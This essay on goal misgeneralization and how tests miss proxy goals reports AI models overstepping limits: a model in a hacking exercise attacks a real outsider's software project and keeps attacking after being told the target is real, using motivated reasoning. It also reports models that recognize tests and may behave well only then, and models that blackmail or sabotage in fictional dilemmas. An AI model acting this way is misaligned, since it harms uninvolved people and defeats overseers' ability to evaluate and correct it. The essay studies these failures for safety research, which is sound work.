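A language-model agent is a neural network trained first to predict huge amounts of text and then, partly by reinforcement learning, to carry out tasks. It acts by writing text, including commands to tools such as a web browser. Testers can alter its environment much as they alter a maze. These tests have shown which facts and instructions change what an agent does, but less about what it pursues, partly because some models recognize that they are being tested.

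### What changes when the environment is text

For a language model, many of the factors are facts stated in a scenario, such as whether a key opens anything or who owns a computer. Editing a sentence is easier than redrawing a maze, but it rarely changes only one thing. Stating that a bystander is real also draws attention to the bystander, and may suggest that someone cares what happens to them.

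In a maze, the tester can count how often two features appeared together in training. A language model's training text is too large and varied for such a count, and developers often keep it private. A proxy could therefore come from almost anywhere in that text.

Training a language model is also too expensive to repeat over many seeds, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could do with their small maze agents. The tester usually has one trained network and runs it many times. This measures how that network behaves, but not what the same training would usually produce. Later versions from the same company can't replace extra seeds, because they differ in much more than the seed.

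### A useless key in a text maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on small grids written as text. The prompt told the model to reach a goal square. The model could see the whole grid and chose one step at a time. On grids 7 squares across, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on grids 15 squares across.

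They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, which they take as evidence that the model did not rely on incidental features of the layout. This evidence is weak if the goal was equally likely to be anywhere. A model with a bias towards the right would then do better in some grids and worse in as many others, so reflecting every grid would not change its average performance. Comparing its performance across goal directions would reveal such a bias.

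Changing the objects had a clearer effect. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it always did. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its few non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. In a third version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs. The margin of error is about nine points, so a model with no preference between the routes would be unlikely to pick up the key this often. To confirm that the key was responsible, a tester would also need to know how often the model takes the same route when the key is removed.

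The agent in Keys and Chests also collected useless keys, but it had trained on levels where keys were scarce and valuable. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the language model was influenced by its training text, where keys in games usually mean progress. If so, a trainer has no particular set of levels to correct.

### A wrong map or a wrong goal

Arghal and colleagues give several reasons why behaviour alone cannot identify such an agent's goal. An agent that keeps failing may lack the ability to succeed. An agent with an unintended goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal. An agent may take a wrong turn because its internal picture of the grid is inaccurate, much as the Pong agents may have misjudged the ball. Arghal and colleagues add that the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's method are unlikely to hold for language models.

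To check for the third problem, they trained a decoder, a small network that uses the model's internal activity to predict what is on each square. It was right for about 70% of squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true locations, but it was poor at finding walls.

They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on these maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, so a faulty map could explain more than half of the mistakes even if the model's goal had not changed.

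Some of those matches must be due to chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. The share of matches was 88.4% in fairly open grids and 37.4% in the most maze-like ones, where fewer moves can match by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did.

A decoder can find information that the model does not use. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced it in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the points where the decoder took its input, had no effect. The decoder covered only grids without keys, so it cannot show whether the model represented the useless key as something to reach.

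### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model attacked a software project belonging to a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described its targets as simulated, so it may have attacked them only because it thought they were part of the exercise. If so, it should stop when told they are not.

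Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. They took a summary from shortly before a key step in the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, most of which stated or implied that the person was real and unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, using simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

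Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so its rate of attack in this set-up was at least 89%, with 95% confidence. The researchers also asked the model about the situation directly, without letting it continue. With about four or more clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. The model could therefore use the clarifications to answer a question, even though they did not stop its attack.

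A further test kept the 16 clarifications and added a section telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The table compares these results with three simple explanations.

| What the attack depends on | Told that the target is real | Also told not to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the target for part of the exercise | Attacks stop | Attacks stop |
| The lack of an explicit prohibition | Attacks continue | Attacks stop |
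| A plan already under way | Attacks continue | Attacks continue |
| Observed | 25 of 25 runs | 3 of 25 runs |

The second explanation fits best, but the test does not establish it. The added section also repeated that the people were real, so the model may have needed more evidence rather than a prohibition. A tester could separate the two by adding only the prohibition. The edited summary still contained plans for continuing the attack. Starting from a summary with no attack under way would show how much those plans mattered.

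The clarifications also varied more than one fact. Some stated that the target was out of bounds, and one stated that the attack would not lead to the hidden data the model had been told to find. The model continued the attack anyway, so an expectation that it would complete the task doesn't explain the model's behaviour either, unless the model also disregarded the statement about the hidden data.

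The stated fact may also have lost influence as the run went on. In the 25 runs with every clarification, the researchers asked the model about the target after each turn, and it increasingly answered that the person was simulated. Its tool results did not justify this. Another model reviewed them and found evidence against a connection with the exercise in 18 runs and evidence for one in only one run.

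Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's faulty arguments consistently supported the conclusion that let it continue. They suspect that training favoured such reasoning when it helped to complete tasks, though they had no access to the training data. The replays cannot show whether the model learned "complete the task" as a proxy for "complete the task within the permitted limits", which would be goal misgeneralization, or whether training rewarded completion by any route, in which case the reward itself was faulty.

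Mythos 5 also carried an attack on an outsider through to its final stage in 60% of runs across 100 other simulated exercises. Five of the other seven models did so at least once.

### When the model recognizes the test

Newer Anthropic models did much better in those exercises. Mythos 5.1 reached the final stage in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. But their written reasoning also included far more references to the possibility that the exercise was testing alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended. For Mythos 5, such references appeared in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

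A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of test runs as tests. Let $m_1$ be its rate of misconduct in those runs and $m_0$ its rate in the others. The tester observes

$$m=r\,m_1+(1-r)\,m_0.$$

If the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, its failure rate on recognized tests, $m_1$, is zero, and its failure rate on unrecognized tests is $m_0=m/(1-r)$. If the observed failure rate $m$ is 1% and the model recognizes 90% of the tests, it fails 10% of those it doesn't recognize. A perfect score is also less informative, because only the unrecognized runs help bound the failure rate in situations the model does not take for tests.

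The tester also has to estimate *r*, and written reasoning can understate it. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified a test of alignment in 45% of cases, although the question may have prompted the idea. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so more often in scenarios about matters such as resisting shutdown, where testers most need a reliable result.

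An agent that notices its environment is simulated can also behave worse than it would in a real one. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it reached the final stage of an attack in 32% of runs. It might attack less if it took the people to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when it attacked a real person.

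More realistic tests reduce both problems but can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 real internet access in the original exercise, and that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. Closing off the environment doesn't remove every clue. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this.

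### Repairing only what the test exposed

After a test exposes misconduct, training the model on similar cases can improve its test score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can achieve its assigned goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They experimented mainly on older Claude models whose training text was collected before Anthropic published these dilemmas, so the models could not recognize them from that text.

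One set of training examples closely resembled the test and showed an AI declining to misbehave. In another set, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave a considered answer. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three kinds of test. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the test |
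|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, AI declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases, AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in one such broad assessment, although its training examples looked less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on test-like cases is risky because it leaves much of the misalignment in place and makes it harder to detect.

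When a model misbehaves in test-like cases, the trainer may not know which factor caused the misconduct, so the model can learn to behave well in one kind of story and still misbehave in others. The argument for convergence assumes that a repair removes the model's reliance on the factor everywhere, which this kind of repair does not do. The Go program's repairs had a similar weakness.

Varied examples are not enough either. To make the advice examples, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, its document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct after training was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons given in the examples matter more than the actions, but they do not fully understand why their methods work.

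What a model learns from such examples also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models different documents about their intended values before identical alignment training. The models could then generalize to different values, so even a complete record of the alignment examples would not be enough to tell what a model had learned from them.

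One experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* resembles randomizing an irrelevant factor. The trainers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to ordinary harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. With these examples mixed into training, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly but significantly faster. Most of its earlier safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on whether tools were present.

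The model's name was another such cue. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar name detaches the model from the character that safety training shaped, so it behaves like the AIs in its original training text. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, rather than on more names. Few of these documents and stories resembled the test, but with a large, well-constructed set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

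## Which proxies can no constructible environment expose?

A language model that recognizes tests can behave well in all of them and badly in real use. Its testers cannot expose this because they cannot build a test that the model mistakes for real use. Simpler environments have similar gaps. If the cheese is yellow in every maze the program can generate, no test built with that program can show whether the mouse follows cheese or anything yellow.

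Let Θ be the level space and *C* the loss of return that the tester is willing to overlook. A proxy goal *R̃* cannot be exposed relative to Θ if no level in Θ is *C*-distinguishing:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\text{-}C\text{-}\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

When *C* = 0, following such a proxy lowers neither the agent's test score nor its reward in further training. A tester may still notice a preference between equally good options, as Arghal and colleagues did when their language model favoured the route with a useless key. This preference is only a clue, and the trainer cannot use the reward to correct it.

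Because the definition refers to Θ, whether a proxy meets it depends on which levels the tester can build as well as on the proxy itself. If a programmer adds a setting for the cheese's colour, the tester can expose the yellow proxy, even though the mouse has not changed. A guarantee over a level space, such as the one for minimax regret, likewise does not apply outside that space. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that if every level accessible before deployment is non-distinguishing, a solution may need different assumptions from theirs.

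### Predicting behaviour outside the level space

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows exactly how well each treatment works on the patients it has seen, 40% of whom have good blood pressure. In deployment, its patients also take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows the success rates the AI would expect under two different beliefs about cause and effect.

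| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in training, under either belief | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the first belief | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second belief | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI has observed, so we can't tell from its past choices which one it holds or which treatment it will now choose.

If the AI's beliefs about its training environment are accurate, an observer can sometimes rule out a choice. Suppose a share *p* of patients in training have good blood pressure, and a treatment works for a share *s* of them. The success rate that the AI expects when everyone has good blood pressure must then lie between

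$$sp\quad\text{and}\quad sp+1-p.$$

In the example, *s* is 50% for treatment A and 100% for treatment B, so the ranges are 20% to 80% and 40% to 100%. They overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If *p* were above two thirds, the ranges would separate and the observer could rule out A. If *p* were 0, as it is for a condition that never occurs in training, such as white cheese, both ranges would run from 0 to 100%.

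### Why the distinguishing level is missing

Some proxies, like the rescaled rewards that Amin and Singh describe, are harmless because they never change what the agent does. For example, a mouse that values cheese at 2 behaves the same as one that values it at 1.

A constant of the simulator can make simulated results a poor guide to real performance. In Habitat, a simulator for training robots to navigate buildings, an agent that bumps into an obstacle slides along it by default. This rule holds in every building, so testing an agent in more buildings can't show that it depends on sliding. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared nine navigation models in simulation and on a real robot, and found a correlation of only 0.18 between their success rates in the two. The agents had learned to exploit sliding to take paths that appeared to cut through walls. With sliding turned off, the simulator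 predicted real performance better.

According to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), four other simulators had the same default, which video games use because it makes characters easier to steer. A real robot stops when its sensors register a bump, so policies that rely on sliding fail badly. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that sliding was still Habitat's default and that the code for one published method appeared to leave it on. These agents were heading for the right place, so they had a faulty skill rather than a proxy goal. But a proxy goal can go unnoticed for the same reason, as in the yellow cheese example.

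The rules of a task can also tie a feature to the goal. In Brown and Young's mazes, reaching the goal object earns 1 point and ends the episode, while each earlier step loses 0.1. An agent whose only goal is to stop the penalties will take the shortest route to the object, and so will an agent whose goal is the object itself. New walls, colours and shapes can't separate these goals. In a choice between two objects, an agent that seeks red crosses because they end the episode would show the same preference as one that seeks red crosses for their own sake.

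To separate them, a tester could add an exit that ends the episode without a reward. Suppose the exit is two steps away and the object is six. Ignoring discounting, the exit gives a return of −0.2 and the object gives 0.5, so an agent whose goal is to reach the object should skip the exit, while one whose goal is to stop the penalties should take it. But the agent would first have to learn what an exit does, and that extra training could change its goal. If no rule change could separate a feature from the goal, the proxy would be harmless, as it is for the mouse that values cheese at 2.

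Some conditions exist only in deployment. Suppose a company tests a payment agent on a copy of its accounts that contains no real money. If the agent can recognize the copy, the tests can't show whether it always follows the rules or follows them only when the money is fake. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats a more serious version of this problem as the central difficulty in making advanced AI safe. Developers can't safely and directly test whether an AI would reject a real opportunity to escape human control, because the test would have to give it one.

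Scale and time also limit what a tester can construct. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes an AI that behaves as people expect until it has enough intelligence or material power to act on its own preferences. A test of a weaker version would not include that intelligence or power. A tester can type a future date into a language model's prompt, but can't supply the events that will have happened by then.

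In other cases a distinguishing level exists, so the proxy does not meet the definition, but nobody is likely to find the level. Suppose the maze program paints each of the 25 squares black or white at random, and the mouse ignores the cheese only when it sees one exact pattern. There are 2²⁵ patterns, or about 34 million, so a million random mazes have about a 3% chance of including that pattern. Searching for high regret doesn't help, because the mouse has no regret on any other pattern, however similar.

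### Levels without a reliable reward

A tester may be able to build a level without knowing what the agent should do in it. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. If the engineer labels all the training examples correctly, predicting whether the code is correct earns the same reward as predicting what the engineer will say. The two predictions differ when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Such code is easy to obtain, but the engineer can't score the agent's answers about it.

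A tester can avoid part of this problem by planting the flaws, because the tester then knows the right answer. This works only for flaws that somebody can devise, and the agent may handle those differently from flaws that nobody understands.

Training can't rule out a proxy that agrees with the intended goal throughout, so an agent trained on correct labels may still be one that predicts the engineer's labels. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes in training, and an agent can learn their pattern, then every agent fully capable at earning the reward predicts the engineer's labels. Adding difficult code labelled by the engineer could therefore strengthen the proxy. The reward signal can also be a proxy, since pursuing it leads to the intended behaviour wherever the signal is correct.

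### Building a wider level space

Developers can respond by building more kinds of level or by training the agent to ask for help in unfamiliar ones. The table shows which cases each approach could cover.

| Why tests miss the proxy | More kinds of level | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| All levels share a constant | Yes, if someone varies the constant | If the agent registers the change |
| The task's rules tie a feature to the goal | Only with different rules | If the agent registers that the rules differ |
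| The condition exists only in deployment | If the agent can't recognize the imitation | If the agent is willing to ask |
| The level is too rare to find | No | If the level looks unfamiliar |
| Nobody knows the right behaviour | No | No |

Building new scenes for a robot is slow in a laboratory or an ordinary simulator. A *world model*, a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, can replace much of that building. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team made one from a video generator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). An image editor alters the opening picture, such as by adding an object or changing the background. As the policy chooses movements, the world model generates what the robot's cameras would show, and people judge from the video whether the robot succeeded.

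The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the world model correctly predicted that handling an unfamiliar object would cause the most trouble, followed by a new background and then extra objects on the table. Its predicted success rates were too low, but they correlated with the real ones at 0.86. In the videos, the policy also seemed to use familiarity as a proxy for the correct object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

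The team also used the world model to test the policies around hazards, and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on real robots. A policy that receives only camera images and an instruction may be unable to tell a generated knife from a real one, so a world model can imitate some real stakes. Real stakes are harder to imitate for a language model that can examine its surroundings and infer that it is in a test.

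A world model can have its own constants, features that stay the same in every video it generates. If it always renders collisions wrongly in the same way, testers who rely on the videos won't discover which policies depend on that error. Trials on real robots are still necessary to catch such errors. A wider level space is also harder to search.

### Asking for help

An agent that asks for help could avoid some mistakes in situations nobody built or imagined beforehand. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and later finds a vase there. Its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so it needs to ask someone. A developer could add vases to the training, but Plaut argues that no training can cover everything, partly because some situations aren't yet possible when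 the agent is trained.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this approach can work even when some mistakes are permanent. Their agent remembers the situations in which it asked a mentor for help and what the mentor did. Before taking an action, it looks for a similar enough situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks again if it finds none. Over *T* steps, both the number of requests and the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor grow more slowly than *T*, so the agent gradually needs less help.

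The growth is only slightly slower when describing a situation takes many numbers. For *n* numbers, the bound on requests grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

With ten numbers and a million steps, that is about 530,000 requests, ignoring constant factors. The proof also assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that advice for one works nearly as well in a similar one, so the measure must include every feature that matters. If it leaves out colour, white cheese will seem familiar to a mouse that has seen only yellow cheese.

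Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested the idea in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far end and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins, where it could request an action from the expert at any step. They tested five rules that triggered a request when the agent's action probabilities indicated uncertainty, for example when the highest probability fell below a threshold. All five rules improved the agent's results, even when requests were rare.

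However, the agent usually asked too late, at the right-hand wall after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it first met the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector for unusual inputs, applied either to the picture or to the agent's internal activity. The version that used internal activity did better than the five rules, but no better than asking at random moments. They suspect that random requests work well because many come early in the level.

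Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on the levels with moved coins to decide when to ask for help, to find out how much better the timing could be. A developer could not do this for conditions that exist only in deployment. Both networks did far better than the other methods. The network given the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's internal activity asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin.

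The evidence for this is indirect. Asking near ledges worked well, so training put little pressure on the second network to detect traces of the coin. Langosco and colleagues also found that the coin had a small influence on their agents. The conclusion is still plausible, because an agent that succeeds by running right gains little from representing the coin. If so, an agent that follows a proxy may be poor at detecting the change that makes the proxy fail.

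Later work has not found a reliable method. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. The paper's version of CoinRun made the levels harder but did not move the coin, so it tested how agents handle unfamiliar levels in general.

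Plaut summarizes newer CoinRun results by Czempin and colleagues (2026), who did move the coin. In their version, once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. Two simple rules did best: asking when no action has a high probability, and asking at random with a fixed probability at each step. Detectors of unusual inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of the level, whether to ask. Plaut points out that random requests during the level do well only because running to the wall carries no penalty in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, a late request would be useless.

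Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking. The method is meant as part of training an agent to be uncertain about its goal, not as a way to catch one that already hides what it is doing.

An agent can also ask its designer which goal was intended, rather than which action to take. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins for 50 steps each, without reward. From these observations, the method produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that received no answer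 and pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.4%.

This could help where nobody has specified a reward but a person would recognize the right outcome. It would not help with code whose flaws the person can't see. The agent also has to explore the new levels before it knows which goal is right. Exploring was safe in CoinRun but might not be where mistakes are permanent.
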